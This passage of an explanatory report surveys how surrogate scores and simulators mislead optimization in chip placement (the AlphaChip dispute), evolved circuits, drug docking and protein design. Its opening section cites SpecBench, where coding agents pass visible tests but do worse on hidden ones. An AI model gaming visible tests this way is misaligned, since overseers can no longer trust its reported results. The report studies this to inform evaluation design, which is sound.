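where σ is the spread of true quality, K measures how far optimization has shifted the choice of answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the surrogate's errors. The logarithm grows slowly, so doubling the useful amount of optimization takes roughly the square of the data, for example a million comparisons instead of a thousand. Experiments with language models fitted the predicted pattern closely.

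Searching longer doesn't by itself fix a flawed score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests to pass and kept a second set hidden. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on the two sets, but longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings the worst gaps grew.

Repairing the simulator can make further search worthwhile again. After Brenner and colleagues blocked floating and overlapping solar panels, the search for a design with three times the base area found its best design at candidate 188 of 200. With five times the base area, however, the search found nothing better after candidate 60.

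## How well do simulators judge circuits, chips and antennas?

Chip designers depend on simulators more than most engineers do because a new chip takes months to manufacture, can cost millions of dollars, and can't be rewired afterwards. Their best simulators are very accurate for conventional designs. Using AI makes this reliance riskier because AI systems produce unconventional circuits and often guide their search with a much rougher score, since an accurate one takes hours to calculate.

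### What the simulators calculate

A circuit simulator such as SPICE calculates the voltage at each junction of a circuit and the current through each part. The total current into a junction must equal the total current out of it, and each part has a formula that relates its current to its voltages. For transistors, these formulas contain many numbers that manufacturers fit to measurements. SPICE solves all the equations together, moves forward by a tiny time step and solves them again.

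For a wire with resistance R that charges a capacitance C, the equation is

C × dV/dt = (V_in − V)/R

and the voltage V gets halfway to its final value after 0.69 × R × C. With 1,000 ohms and 10 femtofarads, that takes 6.9 picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

SPICE is too slow for a chip with millions of logic gates. Timing tools instead add up precalculated delays along each path a signal can take. A path's slack is the time available before the next clock tick minus the time the signal needs, so negative slack means the signal arrives late. If three paths are late by 50, 20 and 10 picoseconds, the worst negative slack is −50 picoseconds and the total negative slack is −80 picoseconds.

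At radio frequencies, the shape of the metal matters as much as the list of parts. Electromagnetic solvers divide the structure into a mesh of small pieces and solve Maxwell's equations for the fields or currents in them to calculate how much of a signal passes through, reflects or radiates. Maxwell's equations are well established, so most of the error comes from a mesh that is too coarse, wrong material properties, and differences between the drawn and manufactured shapes.

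### Process corners and sign-off

Transistors vary from one batch of silicon to the next, so chip makers supply several versions of their transistor models, called process corners. One corner has unusually slow transistors, another has unusually fast ones, and mixed corners have one type fast and the other slow. Designers simulate a circuit at several corners, and at high and low temperatures and supply voltages. If the wire in the example had 20% more resistance, its delay would rise to 8.3 picoseconds, and the chip would have to work with either value.

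Neighbouring transistors on the same chip also differ at random. Designers estimate the effect by repeating a simulation with randomly drawn values. The random differences partly cancel along a path of gates. If 16 gates each take an average of 10 picoseconds, with an independent random variation of 1 picosecond (standard deviation), the path takes an average of 160 picoseconds with a standard deviation of 4. A slow batch that delays every gate by 10% adds 16 picoseconds, because those delays all add up.

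Sign-off is the last set of checks before manufacture. Engineers recalculate the timing at every required corner with their most trusted tools. They also look for drops in the supply voltage, shapes that the factory can't print reliably, and differences between the layout and the intended circuit. These precautions allow for variation in quantities that the models include, but they don't help with physical effects that the models leave out.

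### Thompson's circuit

Digital designers follow rules, such as synchronizing every part to a shared clock, so that a circuit behaves like the simple logic in their simulators. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran a search without those rules or a simulator. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading new settings (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). An evolutionary algorithm set the 1,800 bits that configured 100 of the cells. It tried each circuit on the real chip for five seconds and scored the measured output.

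The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone without a clock, which would have made the task easy. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he held them constant. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

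A standard digital simulator treats signals as zeros and ones and ignores both effects, so it would probably have given this circuit a low score. A search that relied on that score would have discarded a working design.

Testing on real hardware has similar weaknesses. The circuit worked perfectly only over the range of about 10°C that the chip was exposed to during the search. When Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. The measuring equipment also responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit could earn points by copying its input to its output, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson fixed this with two calibration constants that differ by only 0.7%.

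Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would be a physical version of process corners.

### Evolving in simulation and hardware together

Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000), at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, evolved a simple logic gate for a chip with reconfigurable transistors in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*. When they used only SPICE, the highest-scoring circuit failed on the chip, though another top circuit worked. Evolving only on the chip produced a circuit that worked there but failed in SPICE. They write that "evolution finds the easy way out", relying on whatever the test offers.

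They then mixed the two tests. In one version, each circuit's score was the average of its simulated and measured scores. In the other, each circuit went to either the simulator or the chip, with equal probability. A circuit that depended on a quirk of one test would eventually score badly on the other. In all ten mixed runs, the six best circuits of the last generation behaved similarly in the simulator and on the chip.

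A logic gate is a very small test of this method, which would also eliminate any circuit that, like Thompson's, depends on effects missing from the model. Stoica and colleagues accept losing such circuits because engineers can analyse the surviving ones in simulation, including under conditions that nobody has tested on the chip. The group later made evolved circuits in custom silicon. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, by Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, describes this as the first fabrication of circuits with evolved layouts of connections.

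### Strange antennas and radio chips that worked

Electromagnetic simulation has a good record even with strange shapes. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, three small satellites launched in March 2006, carried antennas that look like bent paper clips. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved the shapes, scoring each one with a standard antenna simulator. They built the best designs and measured them in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of evolved antennas reached an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for a pair of the contractor's conventional antennas. When the planned orbit changed, the team evolved a new design for the new orbit.

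These antennas suited simulation well because they consisted of a few pieces of metal wire, and a solver can calculate the currents in such wires accurately. A small error in one bend also changes performance only slightly, whereas a small delay in a digital circuit can make a signal miss the clock tick.

Radio chips are harder because metal structures and transistors have to work together. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University divide the metal layer into a grid of pixels, each filled or empty. A 16-by-16 grid allows about 10^77 patterns, far too many to simulate. The group trains a neural network on simulated examples to predict how a pattern will transmit and reflect signals, then searches for a pattern that produces the desired response. Their 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* extended this method to structures with several inputs and outputs and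 to complete circuits.

The patterns look almost random. *L'IA conçoit des puces que personne ne comprend, mais qui surpassent tout* (Gautherie, 2026) describes the structures on one Princeton chip as unusual or even completely incomprehensible, but calls its performance remarkable. The Princeton group has built several amplifiers this way. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites one whose maximum output power stays within a factor of two of its peak from 30 to 94 gigahertz. Journals and conferences mostly publish chips that worked, so we can't tell from these successes how often a promising simulated layout fails.

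The group's latest work gives engineers some control over how strange the designs are. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites the group's 2026 conference paper on amplifiers for weak signals, which lets the designer choose a style from "classical" to "non-intuitive". Others are looking for ways to check or interpret the patterns. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization* (2026) measures the electric field of a built filter, which could show whether the filter works as the simulator predicts. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) examines whether language models can read such layouts.

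Simulated results in this field vary in how much they prove. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports generating two-layer circuit-board patterns in seconds, with an average error of 0.77 decibels, or about 19% in power. That error is the difference between the target and a surrogate model's prediction. A full electromagnetic simulation could reveal errors that the surrogate misses, and measuring a built board could reveal differences that the simulation misses.

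### The dispute over AlphaChip's score

Google's AlphaChip has caused a long dispute about whether a cheap score can predict the quality of a finished chip layout. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to position a chip's macros, which are large components such as memory blocks. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, call the output of a commercial design tool the "true reward", but the tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a layout. Ten thousand such evaluations, one after another, would take 82 years. They therefore trained AlphaChip on a proxy cost that takes far less time:

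cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Later tests used these weights, but the original paper gave density and congestion less weight. Wirelength is a rough estimate from the smallest box around each set of connected parts. Density measures crowding, and congestion measures how heavily wires fill the available tracks. Markov (2024) points out in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the cost includes no timing calculation. Mirhoseini and colleagues expected shorter wires to go with better timing and lower power.

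A comparison of AlphaChip with human engineers on five blocks of a Google AI chip used a commercial tool as the reference. AlphaChip's designs had a smaller worst timing violation than the engineers' on all five blocks, but a larger total timing violation on three.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested the proxy on 30 AlphaChip layouts of one processor, all with fairly low proxy costs. They completed each layout with a commercial tool, then compared the proxy with the final results using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The proxy's correlation was 0.40 with wirelength and 0.32 with power, but only 0.06 with area, 0.05 with worst negative slack and 0.09 with total negative slack. A correlation of 0.05 means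 that the layout with the better proxy cost also has the better worst slack in about 53% of pairs. With 30 layouts, the area and timing correlations are indistinguishable from zero.

Their results for a larger processor, BlackParrot, show what this can mean in practice. Lower is better in every column:

| Who or what placed the macros | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Worst timing violation (picoseconds) | Total timing violation (nanoseconds) |
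|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 230 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 144 | 356 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 191 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 97 | 322 |

Simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, had the best proxy cost but the worst total timing, while the human expert had the reverse. Wirelength makes up only about 7% of AlphaChip's cost here, so the human's shorter wires did little to offset the penalty for crowding. This case is more extreme than most. Across nine tests, annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six, but AlphaChip had better total timing in six.

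Some of the mismatch is noise in the final timing that arises later in the process, so no early score could predict it. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design, the proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, but the total timing violation ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

### Google's reply

Responding to an earlier version of the critics' study, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) argue in *That Chip Has Sailed* that its correlations were weak but mostly positive, and that weak proxies are common in machine learning. For example, predicting the next word is only loosely related to what people want from a language model. They also object that the correlation test used a single design in old 45-nanometre technology and excluded every layout with a proxy cost above 0.9. They say the critics also skipped AlphaChip's pre-training and gave it too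 little computing power.

The updated study addresses several of these points. It uses Google's pre-trained model, more computing power and an academic 7-nanometre design kit, and the timing correlations are still close to zero. The cutoff, now 1.0, tends to lower the correlations because the proxy may separate terrible layouts from decent ones quite well. But a search has to choose among the layouts with the lowest costs, so their ranking matters most. The study still tests correlation on only one processor, and its academic kit differs from Google's production technology.

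Google's strongest evidence comes from its own chips. In a blind 2020 study, engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks by their final results. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied, and produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts to manufacture in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips.

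Outsiders can't repeat the blind study because the blocks are secret. Both sides have interests at stake, since Andrew Kahng helped develop RePlAce and Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Still, the two sets of results are compatible. Optimizing a weak proxy can produce useful layouts if engineers check them with accurate tools and reject the bad ones, much as re-scoring a shortlist rescued Flynn's searches for genetic circuits. The critics have good evidence that a low proxy cost by itself is a poor guide to timing. Google's deployments are good evidence that the whole process, including those later checks, can produce layouts worth manufacturing.

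### Better scores and AI chip design in 2026

The problem extends beyond AlphaChip. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) ran layouts from six AI methods through a complete design process. Chen and Han (2026) report in *PPAPlace* that all six had worse overall results than a conventional program that uses the chip's logical structure.

Chen and Han then measured how early a score can predict the final timing. They made 20 layouts of each of ten circuits and calculated a score at each stage of the design process. The table gives the average rank correlation with the final worst negative slack, where 1 is perfect agreement:

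| Score | Correlation with final timing | Average time per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated wirelength | −0.03 | Under 1 minute |
| Timing before clock wiring | 0.05 | 5 minutes |
| Timing after clock wiring | 0.38 | 8 minutes |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 12 minutes |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (the reference) | 3.7 hours |

Global routing assigns each wire to a rough route, and detailed routing fixes its exact path. The rough routes apparently contain most of the information needed to rank the layouts, and they take about a twentieth of the time to produce. However, all the layouts came from one conventional program run with different settings, so the 0.86 could be lower for layouts that a search has optimized against this score.

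Twelve minutes is still too long for a search with many thousands of steps. Chen and Han therefore trained a surrogate on the timing after global routing and used it to adjust layouts. The surrogate's rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was only 0.31, up from 0.13 when they trained it on earlier timing estimates. Even so, on five circuits outside its training data, the method improved worst negative slack by 22% and total negative slack by 51% compared with the conventional program. This supports Google's argument that a fairly weak proxy can guide a useful search if it predicts the right quantity.

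Some researchers still optimize the older proxy. Teams in a 2026 macro-placement contest competed for the lowest average proxy cost, and the winners reached 0.9507 (naveenvenkat, *How team Archgen Ranked First*). *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) says the effect of a layout's various features on the final results "remains an open problem".

Commercial AI tools now cover much more than placement. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites AI agents for chip design and verification that Cadence and Siemens announced in February 2026. "Verification" here means checking that the circuit does what its specification requires, rather than checking the simulator. Simulators are more dependable for this task than for predicting timing, because the correct output of a logic circuit is a definite pattern of zeros and ones. However, a simulation covers only the inputs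 someone chose to test.

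## How well do simulators judge drug molecules and proteins?

Drug designers rarely have simulators fitted to measurements of very similar molecules, as chip designers do for transistors, because nobody has made most of the molecules they search through. Their simulators are much cruder, but laboratories can make and test hundreds of the best-scoring molecules, while engineers can't build and test hundreds of aircraft wings. Drug design therefore has unusually good data on how simulated scores compare with physical results.

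### How docking works

Most drugs act by binding to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. A docking program places a simulated molecule in the pocket in many ways, scores each placement and keeps the best. Chemists call the molecule's position and shape in the pocket its pose.

In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) used the program DOCK to look for molecules that bind to CB2, a receptor involved in inflammation. DOCK tried each molecule in about 335 shapes and 1,720 orientations, or roughly 576,000 placements. A faster search with a quarter as many placements covered 1.6 billion molecules in 128,444 processor hours, or about 0.3 seconds per molecule.

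To save time, DOCK calculates the protein's effect on its surroundings only once, on a grid of points. It then looks up the values at the position of each atom in the molecule and adds three terms:

score = van der Waals energy + electrostatic energy + desolvation energy

The van der Waals term favors atoms that fit closely together without overlapping, and the electrostatic term favors positive charges next to negative ones. The desolvation term penalizes removing the water that surrounds the molecule before it binds. A more negative total is better.

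Docking leaves out much of the physics of binding. *Comprehensive Survey of Consensus Docking for High-Throughput Virtual Screening* notes that docking programs usually keep the protein rigid or nearly so, although real pockets can change shape when a molecule enters. According to *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations*, scores often ignore entropy, including the freedom of movement a flexible molecule loses when it binds. Some programs also ignore water.

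Small errors in energy matter because they correspond to large errors in binding strength. The energy of binding is

ΔG = RT ln K

where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and K is the dissociation constant, the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the protein. A lower K means tighter binding. At room temperature, a K of one micromolar corresponds to about −8.2 kilocalories per mole, and binding ten times as tightly lowers the energy by only another 1.4.

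DOCK's scores are nominally in the same units, but only their ranking is useful. In tests on AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin-like antibiotics, the median score was −85.6 for molecules that inhibited the enzyme and −82.8 for those that didn't. Both scores are far too large in magnitude to be realistic binding energies.

### Molecules that cheat the scoring function

Chemical suppliers now sell molecules that they have never made but can make to order. In 2016, chemists could choose from about 3.5 million readily available molecules. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppliers have individually listed close to 100 billion.

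Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) studied how this growth affects docking. They docked 344 million molecules against the dopamine D4 receptor and more than a billion each against the sigma-2 receptor and the serotonin 5-HT2A receptor. They then drew random subsets of the results, from 100,000 molecules to about a billion, and compared the 5,000 best scores in each. They repeated the draw 30 times for each size.

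The scores improved by a roughly constant amount each time the library grew tenfold, with no sign of levelling off. But the very best scores improved faster than the rest. When the researchers looked at the molecules responsible, they found that these didn't fit the pocket especially well. They had high scores because of holes in the scoring function or mistakes in how the software had prepared them:

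- For D4, many of the molecules were strained. DOCK had placed them in contorted shapes without charging enough for the energy needed to hold them there.
- For sigma-2, some molecules had a desolvation cost that was far too low, so the program treated them as if they gave up their surrounding water almost for free.
- For sigma-2 and 5-HT2A, some had the wrong electric charges on their atoms or were in the wrong tautomer, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. A misplaced hydrogen can form a bond with the protein that the real molecule would not.

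When 1.3 billion molecules were docked against sigma-2, more than 98 of the 100 top-ranked molecules had the wrong tautomer. Such artifacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000.

A simple example shows why library size matters so much. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact that outscores every ordinary molecule, and a laboratory can test 100 molecules. A library of a million contains 10 artifacts, which take up 10 of the tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, so all 100 tests go to artifacts. The researchers found the same pattern in a simulation that drew ordinary scores from a normal distribution and artifact scores from a separate one, so docking errors are heavy-tailed.

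Fixing the scoring function is difficult because the artifacts are rare. Before a large search, chemists usually check that docking ranks known binders above similar molecules that probably don't bind, but a test with a few thousand molecules will probably miss an artifact that occurs once in 100,000. The next protein may also expose a different flaw.

### Avoiding the top of the list

The UCSF researchers' main remedy was to test lower-ranked molecules as well as the highest-ranked ones. They divided the top million into five bands (ranks 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and so on) and picked 20 molecules from each. In the billion-molecule example, artifacts fill the first three bands, so 60 of the 100 picks would be artifacts and 40 would be ordinary molecules. In the simulation, spreading the picks reduced the share of artifacts among molecules picked from large libraries from 100% to between 25%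 and 50%.

Choosing lower-ranked molecules makes sense only if they are nearly as likely to bind as the top-ranked ones. Laboratory tests of about 500 molecules each for the D4 and sigma-2 receptors suggest that they are. The hit rate, the share of tested molecules that bind, rose as scores improved and then levelled off. In a billion-molecule search, hundreds of thousands of molecules can score in the range where the hit rate is level, so the molecule ranked 50,000th may be about as likely to bind as the one ranked 50th.

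Another remedy is to re-score the top molecules with a method that has different flaws. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this on the enzyme AmpC by synthesizing 128 high-ranking molecules, including 39 that the other methods had flagged as likely to owe their rank to scoring errors. None of the 39 inhibited the enzyme. If each had a one-in-four chance of working, the probability that all 39 would fail would be less than 1 in 10,000.

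Free energy perturbation is a slower but more complete way to re-score. It simulates the moving atoms of the protein, molecule and surrounding water, gradually switches off the molecule's interactions, and calculates the energy this takes both in the pocket and in water. The difference gives the binding energy. *Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors* describes 88 tested molecules, of which six worked. Docking scores could not separate the six from the others, but free energy perturbation ranked all six in its top 12. The researchers ran this calculation after they knew the laboratory results, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

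These remedies do little about ordinary errors, which make thousands of unremarkable molecules look moderately better than they are. Spreading the picks doesn't help at all, because these errors occur throughout the list.

### Why larger libraries still give better results

In several experiments, the hit rate has risen as libraries grew, though one might expect it to fall if artifacts take over the top ranks. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two searches for AmpC inhibitors, one of 99 million molecules and one of 1.7 billion. The larger search had twice the hit rate, and its inhibitors were more potent. It also found fifty times as many inhibitors, though largely because the researchers tested 1,521 molecules instead of 44.

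Mailhot and colleagues then extended the comparison to 13.2 billion molecules. AmpC almost exclusively binds negatively charged molecules, so they docked all 360 million in the library and tested 241 that scored well. They report hit rates of 2% for the 99-million library, 25% for the 1.7-billion library and 37% for the new one. The rise from 2% to 25% is much larger than the doubling reported in the earlier paper, so the two papers presumably count hits differently.

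The hit rate for the smallest library is also the least reliable. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 44 molecules could easily give a rate anywhere from 8% to 32%. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests. Mailhot and colleagues also acknowledge that their growing experience with AmpC may have improved their hit rate, although they used nearly the same procedure for the last two searches.

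These results are compatible with the growth in artifacts because chemists don't have to test the very top of the list. Across earlier searches, Mailhot and colleagues found that the hit rate was best at around the top 1 in 100,000 molecules, while artifacts started to appear within the top 1 in a million. In a library of 13.2 billion, a chemist can skip the top 1 in a million, which is 13,200 molecules, and still have about 119,000 left in the top 1 in 100,000. In a larger library, the molecules in this range are better, even though more artifacts rank above them.

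Chemists also filter the list before ordering. In the largest CB2 search, 164 million of the 2.6 billion molecules passed the score threshold. Rachman and colleagues removed those that lacked suitable bonds with the protein or resembled known drugs for the receptor, then grouped similar molecules and inspected the best by eye. They ordered 327, of which the supplier could make 290. The hit rate therefore measures the whole process, as did the results for Google's chip layouts, and an automated search that ordered the 100 best-scoring molecules could do much worse.

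The CB2 results also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of library size. The hit rate was 17% both for a search of 7 million molecules (6 hits from 34 tests) and for the search of 2.6 billion (49 hits from 290). The best molecules from the larger library were several times more potent, but Rachman and colleagues had tested more than eight times as many molecules from it. About 3% of the tested molecules from each library bound at one micromolar or better, so part of the improvement in the best hit may come from testing more molecules. The two searches also used different structures of the receptor.

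Docking did predict the poses of two improved CB2 molecules well. When Rachman and colleagues determined their structures by electron microscopy, the atoms were typically 1.8 and 1.1 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from their predicted positions, respectively. Chemists usually count a pose as correct if this distance is below 2 ångströms. But docking scores were still only very weakly related to binding strength.

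### Docking compared with AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2

Newer programs use neural networks to predict the structure of a protein and a molecule together, a method called co-folding. They take the protein's amino-acid sequence and the molecule's chemical formula as input, and they don't have to keep the protein rigid. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 also gives a confidence score for each atom's position. Boltz-2, an open model, has a separate part that predicts how strongly the molecule will bind.

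*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared these programs with DOCK, starting with 489 unpublished structures of molecules bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 predicted about 70% of the poses correctly, Boltz-2 53% and DOCK 40%. Boltz-2 gave the best predictions of potency, with a correlation of 0.6. Its raw predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 15, mostly because they overestimated potency. A straight-line correction reduced this to a factor of 3.5, compared with 4.8 for guessing the average potency every time.

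Every molecule in that test was a real binder. In a drug search, the harder task is to separate binders from the many molecules that only look promising. Kim and colleagues tested this with molecules from three earlier docking searches, whose laboratory results were already known. The last three columns give each score's AUC for telling active molecules from inactive ones, where 0.5 is random guessing:

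| Protein | Molecules tested | Active | DOCK | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 receptor | 506 | 201 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| AmpC | 1,293 | 247 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

DOCK was clearly better than Boltz-2 on AmpC, somewhat worse on sigma-2, and tied with it on D4. AlphaFold 3's confidence was a poor guide on all three, and slightly worse than guessing on D4. DOCK is also about ten thousand times faster than the co-folding programs.

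AlphaFold 3's poor result is less surprising given that its confidence score estimates whether the predicted pose is accurate. A molecule that barely binds can still have an obvious best position in the pocket. There is also reason to doubt that co-folding relies on physics. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered proteins to physically block the binding site, and the programs still placed molecules there with high confidence. On Mac1, AlphaFold 3 often put the molecule in the right place even when it got the shape of the pocket wrong. It missed all 20 cases in which a large loop of the protein had moved.

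The comparison has a selection effect, since chemists had chosen most of these molecules for their docking scores. Suppose a library contains 20 real binders, and docking ranks 10 of them high enough for a laboratory to make them. Boltz-2 might have ranked the other 10 first, but nobody made them, so the comparison leaves them out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is arguably unfair to co-folding models such as Boltz-2.

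But selection can also bias the comparison against docking. Many of the inactive molecules are in the test because docking overrated them. If every tested molecule had almost the same docking score, DOCK's AUC would be close to 0.5, even if DOCK had rejected the rest of the library very well. The original researchers reduced both problems by including some molecules with mediocre or poor docking scores. It is still hard to tell which method the selection favors overall. In a fairer test, each program would choose its own molecules from the same library, and researchers would make and test both sets.

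Kim and colleagues suggest using docking to find new kinds of binders and co-folding to improve those binders and predict their poses. The two methods' scores are only weakly correlated, so combining them might also work better than using either alone.

### Structure predictors as judges of proteins

Protein designers have even more options than chemists. A chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 choices at each position, has about 10^130 possible sequences. Designers use structure predictors such as AlphaFold to judge whether a new sequence would fold into the intended shape.

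Many projects aim to make a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target protein. A design program first proposes a shape that would fit against the target, then a sequence that should fold into that shape. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* describes a test in which AlphaFold 3 uses the binder's sequence and the target's known structure to predict how the two fit together. A design passes if AlphaFold 3 gives the overall structure a high confidence score, if the lowest predicted error between the two proteins is below 1.5 ångströms, and if the predicted complex is within 2.5 ångströms of the intended one. According to the paper, many designs that pass this test don't bind.

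A structure predictor used this way is a surrogate trained mainly on natural proteins that fold properly. It doesn't calculate whether a new chain would be stable, dissolve in water or clump together. These gaps matter most when a search uses the predictor's confidence as its score.

Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, ran such a search with AlphaFold 2 to find proteins whose identical copies would assemble into a ring. The search started from a random sequence, changed it a little at a time, and gave several copies to AlphaFold 2 after each change. The score combined AlphaFold 2's confidence with the symmetry of the predicted ring. Within a few hundred steps, random sequences usually turned into ones that AlphaFold 2 confidently predicted would form symmetric rings.

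Wicky and colleagues made 150 of these proteins in bacteria. Hardly any of the designs yielded a useful amount of soluble protein, and none had both the right size and the right internal structure. The team suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which get high confidence scores from the predictor but have unrealistic physical properties.

### Redesigning the sequences with another model

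Wicky and colleagues kept the predicted shapes but replaced the sequences with new ones generated by ProteinMPNN. Dauparas (2022) introduced this model, which proposes a sequence that should fold into a given protein shape. Given the shapes of natural proteins, it recovers 52.4% of their amino acids, compared with 32.9% for the older program Rosetta. ProteinMPNN also rescued failed designs of several other kinds.

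For each shape, Wicky and colleagues generated 24 to 48 sequences and used AlphaFold 2 to check them. The laboratory results improved enormously:

| | Sequences optimized against AlphaFold 2 | Sequences from ProteinMPNN |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Typical yield of dissolved protein (milligrams per litre) | 9 | 247 |
| Size consistent with the design | Almost none | 52% |
| Number of copies confirmed by a more exact test | None reported | At least 22% |

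They also obtained crystal structures for seven of the new proteins, which typically matched their designs to within 0.6 ångströms. So AlphaFold 2 was a good judge of at least some of these shapes, and most of the problem was in the sequences.

AlphaFold 2 scored the designs in both rounds, but the second round selected much less strongly for its confidence. The original search made hundreds of changes and kept those that raised AlphaFold 2's confidence. In the second round, ProteinMPNN generated sequences without using that confidence, and AlphaFold 2 was used only to choose among a few dozen. An updated version of RoseTTAFold, a different predictor, had low confidence in most of the original sequences but high confidence in almost all of the ProteinMPNN ones. If Wicky and colleagues had checked the original sequences with RoseTTAFold before making the first 150 proteins, they could have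 saved most of the work.

Redesign doesn't remove every weakness. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* examines binders for engineered immune cells. The binders designed with RFdiffusion, a popular method, contained unusually large amounts of alanine, one of the smallest amino acids. The researchers think these designs passed the usual computed tests but bound poorly because alanine's short side chain leaves gaps where the proteins meet.

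### How often designed binders work

*Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that before deep learning, usually fewer than 1% of designed binders worked, and fewer than 0.01% did for some targets. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports success rates of 10 to 100%, depending on the target. BindCraft uses AlphaFold 2 to guide its designs, so optimizing against a structure predictor can work well with suitable safeguards.

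*mBER* used similar methods to design more than a million binders based on small antibodies. It tested them against 145 targets and had significant success on 45% of them. In a filtered set of designs, up to 38% bound to a particular site. A project can do well on success per target but badly on success per design, or the reverse.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), an experiment at Anthropic, tested how well AI agents can run the whole process of designing protein binders. It gave two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, a 16,000-word guide and access to public design tools. The models chose where on each target to bind, generated designs, improved them over several rounds and ranked the best 30. Two outside laboratories tested the designs without knowing their ranks.

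Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. The models' first choices bound 49% of the time. Against the protein RBX1, 28 of 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition, although the models' reading material included that competition's results. Anthropic was testing its own models, but it used independent laboratories and published both failures and successes.

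Binding rates for individual targets differed widely from the average. Of 90 designs for TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 bound, but none of the 90 for MBP, a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose, did. Shanehsazzadeh didn't determine the structure of any design or test whether any had a useful biological effect, so the binders may attach in the wrong place or fail to change what the target does.

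### Which scores predict binding

*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (2025) compared more than 200 computed features on 3,766 binders that laboratories had already tested against 15 targets. The best single predictor was ipSAE, calculated from AlphaFold 3's output. AlphaFold 3 estimates the error e in the position of each amino acid relative to every other. An older score, ipAE, averages these errors over all pairs between the two proteins, including loose ends that are nowhere near the contact. ipSAE ignores pairs with large errors and gives each remaining pair a value of

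1 / (1 + (e/d)²)

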